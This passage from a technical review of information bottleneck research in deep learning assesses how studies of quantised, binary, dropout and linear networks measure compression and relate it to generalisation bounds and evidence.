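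3. Convert the cosines into probabilities, with closer directions receiving more. A temperature setting determines how sharply the probabilities favour the closest ones.
4. Average the probabilities over all tokens in the sample and compute the entropy of the result. Subtract the average entropy obtained separately for each kind of input.

If J is a reference direction drawn with these probabilities, the calculation gives

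I(X′;J) = H(J) − Σ p(x′) H(J|X′=x′).

The study averages this over layers and divides by log 100. X′ is only the current token or the last two to four tokens, rather than the whole text, because longer sequences recur too rarely to be counted reliably. In the terms used here, X′ is a factor of the input, and J is a blurred reading of the activity's direction.

By this measure, OLMo 2 7B, a language model with published training checkpoints, first gained information about both the current and the following tokens. It then slowly lost information about the current token while largely keeping information about the following ones. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the supposed optimum. Pythia 6.9B was still gaining information late in training, which the study attributes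 to too little training. The 7B model still showed both phases with only 50 reference directions or with other collections of text.

The decline is evidence of a change in geometry, but that change may not be clustering. I(X′;J) falls if the directions for different tokens become more alike. It also falls if the directions for one token spread out across contexts, which raises H(J|X′) and is the opposite of clustering by token. The second possibility fits the study's other finding that, in the larger OLMo 2 models, a smaller share of the measured information is about the current token and a larger share is about its context than in the 1B model. In either case, a decoder that used the full activity might still identify the token perfectly.

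The claim that training approaches "optimal compression" depends on a simplified bound. The bottleneck curve was computable only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. For larger ones, *Learning is Forgetting* assumes a straight line on which information about the input equals information about the output. The data processing inequality rules out points above this line, but the paper acknowledges that the true curve may lie below it. The paper defines "optimality" as the ratio of the two information estimates. Across 47 open-weight models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, compared with only 0.08 for output information alone. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so the correlation does not show that compression improved any of them.

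## Networks whose information is finite

A binned estimate rounds the network's activity, but the network itself passes on the unrounded values. If the network does the rounding, it actually loses information, and the information its layers carry about the input is finite and can change during training. Some researchers have studied networks of this kind, in which each neuron can output only a few values, and others have studied networks that add continuous noise as they run.

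### Counting the states of quantised networks

Engineers developed quantisation to make networks small and fast enough for mobile devices. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used it to settle what happens when nobody has to choose bins for the measurement. During training, a k-bit layer works as follows:

1. The layer computes its outputs as usual, including the activation function.
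2. The training program tracks the layer's smallest and largest outputs over the epoch and places 2^k evenly spaced values between them.
3. It maps each output to one of these values and passes only that value to the next layer.

The gradients still use full precision, because a step function has no useful slope. A layer of d neurons, each with k-bit activity, has at most 2^(kd) activity patterns. Three neurons have at most 4,096 patterns at 4 bits each and about 17 million at 8 bits each. The layer's information about the input is the entropy of the patterns that occur.

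Lorenzen and colleagues call their values exact, meaning exact for a distribution in which every item in the data set is equally likely. For the 2017 task, they counted all 4,096 inputs, including those left out of training, so the data set is the whole population. For MNIST, the values are exact for the images in the data set but only estimates for handwritten digits in general.

They trained 8-bit networks on the 2017 task for 8,000 epochs, 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. The output layer fitted and then compressed with both activation functions. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer also fitted and then compressed, although a small early dip interrupted its fitting phase. The earlier tanh layers held nearly all the information throughout, so they had little room to fit or compress. In the ReLU networks, the hidden layers fitted but did not noticeably compress, and the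 last hidden layer's information about the input rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

At 32 bits, almost no information disappeared between layers, while at 4 bits more of the layers separated on the information plane and the curves resembled those from the earlier binned estimates. The 4-bit networks were also less accurate than unquantised ones, from which Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse bins discard details the network needs. That is plausible, but the loss of accuracy was small, and 4 bits allow only 16 values per neuron, fewer than the 30 bins used in 2017.

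"Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks" concludes that the 2017 result was not an artefact of binning, but that the critics were right to say some networks don't compress. Both can be true because compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. The first conclusion is too broad, because most layers seemed to compress in 2017, whereas only the last hidden layer and the output layer did in the networks quantized to 8 bits. The compression seen in the earlier layers did depend on coarse bins.

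The experiment does not refute the explanation based on saturation either. Saturated tanh outputs gather at the outermost of the evenly spaced values, just as they gathered in the outermost bins. This destroys information in a quantised network, whereas in the 2017 network it only lowered the measured value. Lorenzen and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they have merely moved the rounding elsewhere, and reply that their figures now measure what the network actually transmits. As with adaptive bins, the permitted values depend on the range of each layer's activity, so the overall scale of that activity does not affect the count.

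A further experiment raises doubts about the fitting phase. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 epochs on shuffled labels before giving them the correct ones. Accuracy did not improve during those epochs, yet the hidden layers gained information about the correct labels, most noticeably with ReLU. The layers had become better at distinguishing inputs, which usually increases their information about any property of those inputs. A rise in a hidden layer's label information therefore does not show that the network has learned the task.

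The MNIST experiments used 8-bit ReLU networks whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 neurons to 8, 4 and 2. The hidden layers showed small compression phases at around epoch 1,500, so ReLU does not rule out compression. The two-neuron layer limited accuracy to about 90%. A network with four layers of ten neurons reached about 95% or more, as did a small convolutional network. In both, the hidden layers' information about the input stayed close to the maximum of log₂ n throughout training, so the information plane showed almost nothing about these more accurate networks, even with exact counting.

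### Why counting patterns needs so many samples

In a 2026 study, Nothnagel and Geiger took quantisation to its limit by giving the neurons in the fully connected hidden layers only two possible outputs, 1 if the summed input is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights kept full precision. A layer of d such neurons has 2^d possible output patterns, so its input information is at most d bits, even if the inputs are continuous.

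A finite quantity can still be hard to estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger use the plug-in estimate, which counts how often each pattern occurs in a sample of n inputs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. In a wide layer, every input in the sample may produce a different pattern. Each frequency is then 1/n, and the estimate is

−n · (1/n) log₂(1/n) = log₂ n,

whatever the true entropy. They demonstrated this with samples of 1,000 random binary vectors. A vector of 20 fair bits has an entropy of 20 bits, but the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or 9.97. In their simulations it began to fall short at about seven or eight dimensions.

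To decide which layers they could measure, they used a theoretical result that compares the sample size with K²/log² K, where K is the number of possible patterns. With logarithms to base 2, the comparison looks like this:

| Binary neurons | Possible patterns K | K²/(log₂ K)² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 334 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,486 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.7 billion |

Nothnagel and Geiger therefore consider about seven neurons safe with 800 samples and ten with 10,000. These widths seem sensible, but they are only guidelines because the result concerns rates of growth and leaves a constant factor open. When every pattern occurs often, the plug-in estimate falls short by approximately (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of possible patterns and n the number of samples. This is 0.11 bits for seven neurons and 800 samples, and 0.07 bits for ten neurons and 10,000.

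### What 375 binary networks showed

Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each, on the 2017 task, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The networks ranged from ones with a few narrow layers to LeNet5, a small convolutional network that they modified to have binary fully connected layers. In most experiments they added weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at ten different strengths. They trained the networks for 3,000 epochs and estimated information only from inputs not used in training.

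In all the groups of experiments, input information ended below its peak to some degree. The compression factor, which compares a layer's average over the last 50 epochs with its peak, was at least 25% in a large majority of the groups. Stronger weight decay tended to increase compression on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10, but the effect was less clear on the other two data sets.

Networks with the same score behaved quite differently during training. In a 1024-20-20-20-10 network on MNIST, the last hidden layer compressed within the first hundred epochs, and its input information ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Its activity had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. In a small network on FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it held as much as the layer before, which means it was merely recoding that layer. In LeNet5 on CIFAR-10,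 input information fell early, before label information had risen much, which reverses the order proposed in 2017.

Input information was highest at the first epoch in all three networks. Random starting weights give binary neurons random outputs, so different inputs produce many different patterns. In a tanh network, small starting weights put all the outputs near zero, where they share a few bins. The initial rise in binned estimates of input information can therefore come from the small scale of the starting activity. The binary networks also show why a positive compression factor is weak evidence for the 2017 account. The factor is positive whenever input information peaks before the end of training, so a steady decline from the first epoch counts as compression even without a fitting phase.

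This helps to explain why an earlier study seems to disagree. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) restricted both weights and activations to −1 and 1. On the 2017 task they found no explicit compression phase. On MNIST, information about the input fell from the start, while the network was still fitting the labels, and they concluded that binary networks fit and compress at the same time. They suggest that such networks are too limited to store detail about individual inputs and must find compact representations immediately, but they did not test this by varying the networks' capacity alone.

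Nothnagel and Geiger also asked whether networks with less input information classified new data better. For each architecture and layer, they ranked the runs by final input information and by final accuracy, then computed the rank correlation. A negative value means that runs with less input information tended to be more accurate, as the bottleneck theory would suggest. A positive value means that they tended to be less accurate. The results included the following:

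| Data set | Network | Rank correlation, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | 10-8-6-4 | +0.55 |
| MNIST | 1024-20-20-20-10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | Hourglass, which narrows and then widens | +0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck, which narrows before a final layer of ten neurons | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with other layer widths | +0.49 |

At the 5% level, 12 of the 19 correlations were significantly positive, four were significantly negative, and three were indistinguishable from zero. Two of the positive ones come from layers of eight and ten neurons on the 2017 task, and those layers are too wide for the roughly 800 samples used there.

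These correlations don't isolate the effect of compression, because the runs also differ in weight decay, which affects both input information and accuracy. In a small LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose and then fell as weight decay increased, while input information kept moving in one direction. The sign of the correlation would therefore depend on whether only weak or only strong penalties were tested. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can have low input information because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn anything useful. Their results do show that the more compressed of two networks is not always the more accurate.

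### When too few samples matter

Nothnagel and Geiger argue that the earlier studies of quantised networks used far too few samples. Raj and colleagues measured layers of 20 binary neurons on MNIST. Each layer has about a million possible patterns, but the data set has tens of thousands of images. The MNIST networks of Lorenzen and colleagues include a layer of eight 8-bit neurons, which has 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, possible patterns. By the same rule, a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples.

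These numbers overstate the difficulty if a layer uses only a few of its possible patterns. The 1024-20-20-20-10 network needed little more than ten in its last hidden layer. Nothnagel and Geiger accept this but reply that nobody knows the number of patterns in advance, and that estimates near log₂ n early in training are a sign that the sample is too small. Their reply is a good reason to distrust a flat curve at log₂ n on MNIST, since the true value could be changing well above it. It is a weaker objection when the estimate falls by a large amount. On average, the plug-in estimate is too low, usually by more when the true entropy is high, so a small sample is more likely to mask compression than to make it appear where there is none.

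The objection does not apply to the 2017 task when one counts all 4,096 input patterns, as Lorenzen and colleagues did. Each input has a known probability of 1/4,096, so the frequencies in the count are the true probabilities. A layer with 10 neurons at 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰ possible patterns, but this number does not matter because only 4,096 inputs ever reach the layer. A value of 12 bits therefore means that the layer separates every input, whereas a value of log₂ n on a sample of n inputs would leave the true information unknown.

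Nothnagel and Geiger estimated information on this task from the 20% of patterns they held out, about 800, so their estimates could not exceed 9.7 bits. This introduced a sampling problem that enumerating all the patterns would have avoided. The older study's figures are therefore more reliable for the task on which the dispute began, although the newer study's treatment of images is more careful.

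### Dropout makes the noise part of training

Goldfeld and colleagues made information finite by adding Gaussian noise to each layer, but few practical networks work that way. Dropout, by contrast, is a common training method that multiplies each neuron's output by a random number:

T = f(X) ∘ D,

where f(X) is the layer's usual output, D holds one random number per neuron and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, asked which kinds of dropout make input information finite.

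Binary dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, does not. Let B be the pattern of neurons that are on and off. Because B is independent of the input,

I(X;T) ≥ I(X;T|B) − H(B).

For a network with d neurons subject to dropout, the entropy H(B) of the dropout mask B is at most d bits. B has a small but positive probability of leaving every neuron on. The layer then behaves like a deterministic one, and its information about the input is infinite under Amjad and Geiger's conditions. The average information over all values of B is therefore infinite, and because H(B) is finite, I(X;T) is infinite too.

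Continuous noise can keep a network's information about its input finite. Gaussian dropout, for example, multiplies each neuron's output by a random number with mean 1 and variance σ², so the noise has a standard deviation of σ times the size of the output. Adilova and colleagues prove that this noise keeps the information finite under mild conditions. For a ReLU network, it is enough that the inputs lie in a bounded region and have a bounded probability density. The data processing inequality then extends the result to all later layers.

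Multiplying each neuron's output by noise also solves the rescaling problem that affected earlier estimates. Doubling the output doubles the noise, so rescaling neurons, even individually, does not change the information about the input.

Adilova and colleagues computed h(T) − h(T|X). The second term has a simple formula because, for any one input, the activity of the first dropout layer is Gaussian. They estimated the first term by approximating the distribution of T with a mixture of Gaussians centred on the layer's noiseless activities. They applied this method to three networks with Gaussian dropout: LeNet and a fully connected network on MNIST, and a ResNet18 with an extra 128-neuron layer on CIFAR-10. Test accuracies ranged from 94% to 99%.

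Adilova and colleagues' estimate of the information fell clearly during training in all three networks. Binned estimates from the same networks did not fall with any number of bins, and with very fine bins they stayed at log₂ n. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that binning creates compression. Adilova and colleagues suggest that either the information falls without the activations clustering, or there were too few samples for binning to work.

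They also tested information dropout, in which the network learns how much noise to add and training penalises input information directly. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed clearly with a weak penalty and hardly at all with a strong one. A version with a quarter of the filters did not compress even with the weak penalty. Its input information rose to about the level to which the larger network's had fallen. Because the penalty acts on the same quantity that the information plane plots, these curves provide little evidence about what ordinary training would do.

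The method behind the Gaussian results covers only the first dropout layer, so it cannot compare compression across depth. The results also apply only while dropout is on, as it was when Adilova and colleagues took their measurements. Users normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic and its information about the input infinite again.

Another reason for caution is that the estimates were often orders of magnitude larger than the label information, which is at most 3.3 bits for ten classes. To save time, the mixture used only some of the recorded activities. An image left out of the mixture may produce activity far from every centre, which makes the estimated entropy very large. If training then draws images of the same class together, the estimate will fall sharply, even if the true information falls much less. The measured compression might therefore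 still partly reflect clustering. Adilova and colleagues say that their experiments neither confirm nor refute the bottleneck hypothesis.

### Compressing the data before estimating

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues tried to avoid the exponential growth in the number of samples by reducing the dimensions first. If images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, a short code for their position on it should preserve nearly all the information.

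In one study, researchers trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a little Gaussian dropout after every layer. They used an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a short code, to reduce each image to four numbers. They did the same for each layer's activity with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then estimated the information between the compressed images and the compressed activity from the distances between neighbouring points. In tests on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, where they knew the true information, this estimator was more accurate than the others they tried.

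They found no clear large-scale compression phase. Input information rose and fell several times, and the number of rises and falls seemed to differ between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training error. This conflicts with the 2017 account, in which compression begins once the error has almost stopped falling. It also differs from the clear compression that Adilova and colleagues found on MNIST, but the two studies used different layers, estimators and amounts of noise. With less noise, input information includes finer differences between activations, so it could change differently in the two networks even if both estimates were perfect.

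Butakov and colleagues criticise the dropout estimator because its mixture also needs an exponentially growing number of samples. Their own method reduces this problem but relies on compression, which they prove can destroy any amount of information. Suppose an input has two independent Gaussian numbers, the first with a much larger variance, and a variable V depends only on the second. Principal component analysis with one component keeps only the first number. If V and the second number have a correlation of 0.99, the compressed code loses all 2.8 bits of information that the input held about V.

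Four dimensions are few even for MNIST. Butakov and colleagues cite an estimate that its images vary in about 12 or 13 dimensions, though they say that 3 to 10 can preserve the main features. The information between the two codes cannot exceed the layer's true information about the input, but the gap may change as the network trains. A fall in one of their curves could therefore mean that a layer lost information about the image, or that the information moved out of the four dimensions the analysis kept.

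## Whether gradient noise causes compression and whether compression helps generalisation

The 2017 theory also includes two causal claims, that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent produces compression and that compression is why deep networks predict well on new data. Either claim could be false even if networks do compress.

### One run's weights and the spread across runs

Saxe and colleagues reject the weakest step of the diffusion argument, the inference from the entropy of the weights to uncertainty about the input, H(X|T). The entropy of the weights describes how they vary between training runs, while H(X|T) concerns a single run.

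A one-bit network shows the difference. Let X be a fair bit, let each training run settle on a weight W that is another fair bit, and let T = X ⊕ W. The entropy of W is then maximal. Someone who sees T without knowing W learns nothing about X, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. But within a single run W is fixed and T determines X, so the uncertainty is zero. The next layer trains alongside this one and can adapt to the value W takes in that run.

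This objection exposes a gap in the argument, but noise could still cause compression in some other way. Removing the noise would test this.

### Training without random batches

Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the whole training set, so nothing about training is random once the starting weights are chosen, and the weights cannot diffuse. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks this way and compared them with networks updated on one randomly chosen example at a time. The two methods produced largely the same paths on the information plane. The tanh networks compressed strongly with both methods, and random sampling also made little difference in linear networks.

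Random batches are therefore not necessary for the kind of compression measured in 2017, though they might affect how much occurs. Geiger cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the softmax layer compressed more under stochastic gradient descent than under Adam. But Adam uses random batches too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient noise.

Random batches are not sufficient for compression either, since the ReLU layers that Saxe and colleagues trained with them did not compress. That result could be due to binning, but Geiger reports one from Nguyen and Choi that could not. On the 2017 task, they trained a network whose neurons switch on at random, with probabilities set by the previous layer, which let them calculate the information exactly. Under stochastic gradient descent, the layers' information about both the input and the label rose throughout training. Even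 a training objective that penalised input information did not produce a compression phase.

### Why the gradients start to disagree

The other evidence for diffusion was that M/S, the ratio of the average gradient to the spread of gradients, fell at about the epoch when compression began. Saxe and colleagues found the same step-like fall in every setting they examined, although only some of the networks compressed: tanh and ReLU networks on the 2017 task, networks trained on MNIST, and linear networks. They also pointed out that earlier work on optimisation had described two such stages in general terms, for example as a search phase and a convergence phase.

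A model with a single weight shows why the ratio falls. Suppose the data follow y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent standard normal variables, and the model predicts wx. With half the squared error as the loss, one example's gradient is (w − 1)x² − εx. Over all examples, this has mean w − 1 and variance 2(w − 1)² + 1, so

M/S = |w − 1| / √(2(w − 1)² + 1).

The last column of the table gives the input information when one adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to wx for measurement only.

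| Weight w | M/S | Input information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.43 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 bits |

While the weight is much too small, training on most examples increases it. At the best weight the average gradient is zero, but because the examples are noisy, some still increase the weight and others decrease it. The ratio therefore falls as learning succeeds, and in this case the input information rises at the same time.

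Saxe and colleagues trained a slightly larger version of this model, with one hidden neuron, and saw the ratio fall while the weights grew. It also fell under full-batch training, where only the average gradient moves the weights, so the spread between examples has no effect on them. A low ratio therefore does not by itself mean the weights are diffusing. In the 2017 networks, the ratio may have fallen at about the time compression began only because both happened as the training error levelled off.

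### Four combinations of compression and generalisation

A network generalises well if it performs nearly as well on new data as on its training examples. Saxe and colleagues found networks with every combination of compression and generalisation:

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh network on the 2017 task | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Does not compress | ReLU network on the 2017 task; linear network | linear network |

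The linear networks learned from an artificial "teacher", a fixed random rule that generated the data:

Y = W₀X + ε₀.

The input X had 100 independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, and the rule and the noise ε₀ contributed equally to the variance of Y. The "student" had 100 hidden neurons without activation functions and one output. In this setup, the error on new data can be calculated exactly as the squared distance between the teacher's weights and the student's overall weights, multiplied by the variance of each input entry, plus the variance of the noise.

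One student, trained on full batches, generalised well and showed little overtraining, meaning its error on new data hardly rose as training continued. Another, trained on batches of five, overtrained substantially and lost information about the label. Information about the input did not fall in either student, nor in a deeper one with five hidden layers of 50 neurons.

Saxe and colleagues explain the overtraining by citing Advani and Saxe, who found that it is worst when the number of training examples equals the number of inputs. But Saxe and colleagues report 100 training examples for both students in the 2018 and 2019 versions of their paper, so the student that generalised well should have overtrained too. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the training methods may account for the difference. Either way, their main point holds, because it requires only that two networks differ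 in their error on new data while their information about the input changes in similar ways during training.

The overfitting tanh networks were trained on about 1,200 of the 4,096 patterns in the 2017 task. Accuracy on the remaining patterns, averaged over eight networks, showed modest overfitting while compression continued. The 2017 networks trained on 5% of the patterns behaved similarly.

Measured compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, but it could still help some networks generalise. Testing this would require varying compression alone, whereas the networks in the table also differ in activation function, amount of data or training method. Goldfeld and colleagues have come closest so far by constraining a noisy tanh network's weights to be nearly orthonormal, which almost eliminated compression without lowering test accuracy. But the constraint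 also regularises the weights, which might have improved accuracy enough to hide any harm from losing compression.

The linear results also have limits. Saxe and colleagues measured the information by adding noise of fixed size, so the estimate rises as the weights grow. Their inputs varied equally in every direction. They note that in real tasks the directions that vary most may also be the most relevant, but they did not investigate this.

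### Larger random models and the survey tally

Most of these networks are tiny, but Geiger describes calculations by Gabrié and colleagues for a network with layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 neurons. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for estimating the entropy of very large random systems. The method requires random weight matrices whose statistics stay the same under rotation, so they designed the network to preserve this property during training. To make the information finite, they assumed Gaussian noise with a variance of 10⁻⁵.

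Input information decreased during training, sometimes after a short rise, when the network combined linear layers with either ReLU or hardtanh. Hardtanh is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range. With hardtanh alone, the result depended on the size of the starting weights. Compression did not coincide with improvements in generalisation, and Gabrié and colleagues concluded that the two may not be linked. The ReLU result adds to the evidence that ReLU networks can compress, although Geiger warns that the estimate may again reflect geometry because of the assumed noise.

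Geiger's survey table lists what 20 studies claimed about a causal link between compression and generalisation. At least six argued against a link. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued for one, as did Cheng and colleagues, while Chelombiev and colleagues reported evidence on both sides. About half made no claim. The count alone is weak evidence, because several studies used the same 2017 task and their estimators measured different things.

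Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the studies that Geiger counts against a link between compression and generalisation. He and Alemi studied infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, in which the activity for each input follows a Gaussian distribution across the ensemble, so input information is finite. They found no compression phase. But when the ensembles overfitted a synthetic regression task, label information fell and input information rose, as the bottleneck theory would predict. Low input information can therefore accompany good generalisation without a compression phase.

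Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it, and calls the proposed connection "highly questionable". His main reason is that wide and convolutional layers often keep nearly all the measurable information about a data set while their networks perform very well. Networks that are invertible by design are further evidence against the link. He also doubts that clustering is necessary for generalisation, since the network with nearly orthonormal weights did well without tight clusters, but he thinks clustering by class is plausibly sufficient. Where a low estimate of input information accompanies good generalisation, he recommends looking for the reason in what the estimator measures.

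### A generalisation bound with two information terms

The best argument that compression helps generalisation is mathematical. Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed a generalisation bound containing 2^I(X;T), which treated the layers as fixed before the training data were drawn. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample for layers that learn from the same data. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) corrects the bound.

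The old bound can fail when a network's first layers act as a lookup table, memorising the labels of 1,000 training examples and outputting 0 for every other input. T then holds at most 1 bit about the input, even though the function that computes it is complex. With δ = 0.05, the bound limits the gap between training and expected loss to about 0.05. But if the two labels are equally common and few inputs recur, the network makes no errors in training and is wrong about half the time on new data.

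Kawaguchi and colleagues add a term for that function. Let φ_ℓ be the map from the input to layer ℓ, let D be the training set, and let Δ be the expected loss minus the training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, Δ is no greater than the following quantity for any hidden layer:

G₃ √{([I(X;T_ℓ|Y) + I(φ_ℓ;D)] ln 2 + G₂) / n} + G₁/√n.

I(φ_ℓ;D) is the information that the learned map contains about the training set, and the weights that define the map can replace it in this term. G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically with n, while G₁ also depends on the square root of I(φ_ℓ;D). For the lookup table, I(φ_ℓ;D) is of the order of 1,000 bits, as large as n, so the bound no longer guarantees good performance.

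The other term, I(X;T|Y), is the information a layer holds about the input beyond what the label accounts for:

I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

This excess can be zero if the layer summarises the label perfectly, whereas I(X;T) cannot fall below the information the layer retains about the label. The new bound also grows much more slowly with information than the old one. If a layer has 12 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, 2^I(X;T) is 4,096, while the excess of 11 bits contributes 11 ln 2, or about 7.6. These figures cannot be compared directly as bounds because the new bound has additional factors.

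The bound takes the smallest value over all layers. If the label depends only on the input, the excess cannot increase with depth, but in deeper layers φ_ℓ includes more weights and can hold more information about the training set. Another bound for the output layer contains only the weight term, so a network whose weights hold little information about its training set is guaranteed a small gap even if its hidden layers discard nothing.

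The theorem assumes independent training examples from one distribution, a bounded loss, and finite sets of possible inputs and maps, as on a digital computer. For continuous inputs, Kawaguchi and colleagues allow information to be computed from binned activity but add 2C to the bound, where C is the largest change in loss that rounding the activity can cause. Wider bins lower the information but can raise C, so an analyst can't improve the guarantee merely by widening the bins. For the bound, this is a good answer to the complaint that bins are arbitrary.

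### Tests of the bound

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes. Each network produced Gaussian features in its last hidden layer, and training held an estimate of their input information near 1.5, about half of its unconstrained value. The networks differed in architecture, weight decay, training data and random seed. Across them, the generalisation gap in loss had the following correlations:

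| Measure | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 |
| Weight information up to the measured layer | 0.02 |
| Input information | 0.37 |
| Excess information | 0.38 |
| Excess plus weight information | 0.41 |

Input information could still correlate with the generalisation gap because the correlations use a different estimator from the one held steady during training. The combined measure predicts the gap best, but only by a small margin, and it leaves most of the variation unexplained. In another 216 networks, with deterministic features and ten bins per neuron, adding the weight term again improved the predictions. Training with an explicit bottleneck penalty made the feature measures worse predictors of the gap.

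In the test closest to ordinary practice, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks, each on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, without any constraint on information. The information estimates again used noise added only for the analysis. The researchers chose the noise level that best fitted the observed features, among those for which the estimates fell with depth.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
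|---|---|---|
| Input information, average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Input information, lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight information, whole network | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Excess plus weight information, lowest layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

These correlations are much stronger. The combined measure has a clearly higher linear correlation, but average input information ranks the networks almost as well. Both results support the idea that compact representations go with small generalisation gaps, whereas Nothnagel and Geiger found correlations of mixed sign in binary networks. But the networks also differed in weight decay and batch size, and either could change both the information estimates and the gap.

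The theorem and the tests do not show that ordinary training compresses, because both concern trained networks and not how information changes from one epoch to the next. The theorem bounds a trained network's generalisation gap in terms of the information the network holds, and the tests compare finished networks. If every input produces a distinct activity pattern, as is usual in a noiseless network, I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y) in every layer at every epoch. For the 2017 task, that is about 11 bits before and after training, so this term cannot explain any improvement during training.

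A network can also have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. One that gives every input the same output has no excess information and almost no gap, but it classifies at chance. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control generalisation error.

### A new complexity term based on synergy

More recently, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, restored a consistent compression phase by changing what the horizontal axis measures. Their theory relies on synergy, the information that features of the input provide only in combination. They replace input information with

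C = (1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)],

where N is the number of input features, Xᵢ is one feature, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the labels, weighted towards correct predictions. The hidden layers do not appear in this formula, so each network has one curve instead of one per layer.

When the input is two independent fair bits, a and b, and the network predicts the label perfectly, C depends on the label. If the label is a ⊕ b, C is 0, because neither bit alone gives any information about the output. If the label is a, C is half a bit. In both cases the output holds 1 bit of information about the input. C can therefore change while the total information retained stays the same, so a fall in C does not establish the loss of input information claimed in 2017.

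On the 2017 task, Westphal and colleagues found that C fell during training with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish, whereas the standard binned estimate fell only with tanh. They also found that C fell in residual networks with 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, after reducing each image from 3,072 numbers to 50. In the 20-layer networks, C tended to fall while label information rose, without a separate later phase. The measurements use bins, and the plots rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, so they don't show how large the falls were.

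Westphal and colleagues also argue that synergy improves generalisation. They trained residual networks on randomly cropped and flipped images, then trained a second network to predict the first network's outputs from the unaltered images. They took what the second network failed to predict as a measure of synergy between the image and the random alteration. Across networks of different depths, this measure correlated at −0.79 with the generalisation gap. The interpretation is doubtful, because crops and flips are normally used to teach a network to ignore them, and a classifier that correctly ignored them all would score zero. Depth could also have affected both the score and the gap.

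## Losing one factor versus losing information about the input

Training on cropped and flipped images teaches a classifier to ignore how an image is cropped and whether it is flipped. The information plane has no axis for the loss of information about a single factor like these. A layer's information about the input, I(X;T), and its information about a factor, I(F;T), can move in opposite directions.

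### Thirty relevant inputs and seventy irrelevant ones

Saxe and colleagues demonstrated this in the paper where they disputed the compression phase. They had found networks that generalised without compressing, and they wanted to reconcile this finding with the reasonable intuition that a network must ignore inputs that contribute only noise if it is to generalise well.

Saxe and colleagues returned to their linear student and teacher but divided the 100 inputs into two groups. Thirty affected the teacher's output, and the other 70 had teacher weights of zero, so they carried no information about the label. The student trained on random batches of five examples. As before, the researchers added noise only for the analysis.

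The layer's total information about the input showed no compression phase. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

The result supports part of the 2017 theory. The student lost information that it didn't need, but its total information about the input didn't fall, even though 70% of its inputs were irrelevant. Evidence against a general compression phase therefore doesn't show that networks keep everything. The total can also fall if the network loses enough irrelevant information. Spiridonov and colleagues interpret the ReLU compression that Gabrié and colleagues found as an effect that can occur when a task contains both relevant and irrelevant information.

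### One neuron with two factors

A single neuron is enough to separate the two quantities. Let the input consist of a relevant factor R and an irrelevant factor F, which are independent standard normal variables, and let

T = aR + bF + Z,

where Z is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The variance of T is 1 + a² + b². For Gaussian variables, mutual information is half the logarithm of the variance before one learns something divided by the variance that remains afterwards. This gives

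I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + a² + b²),

I(F;T) = ½ log₂[(1 + a² + b²) / (1 + a²)],

I(F;T|R) = ½ log₂(1 + b²).

The last quantity is what T reveals about F to someone who already knows R.

| Weights (a, b) | Input information | Information about F | Information about F, given R |
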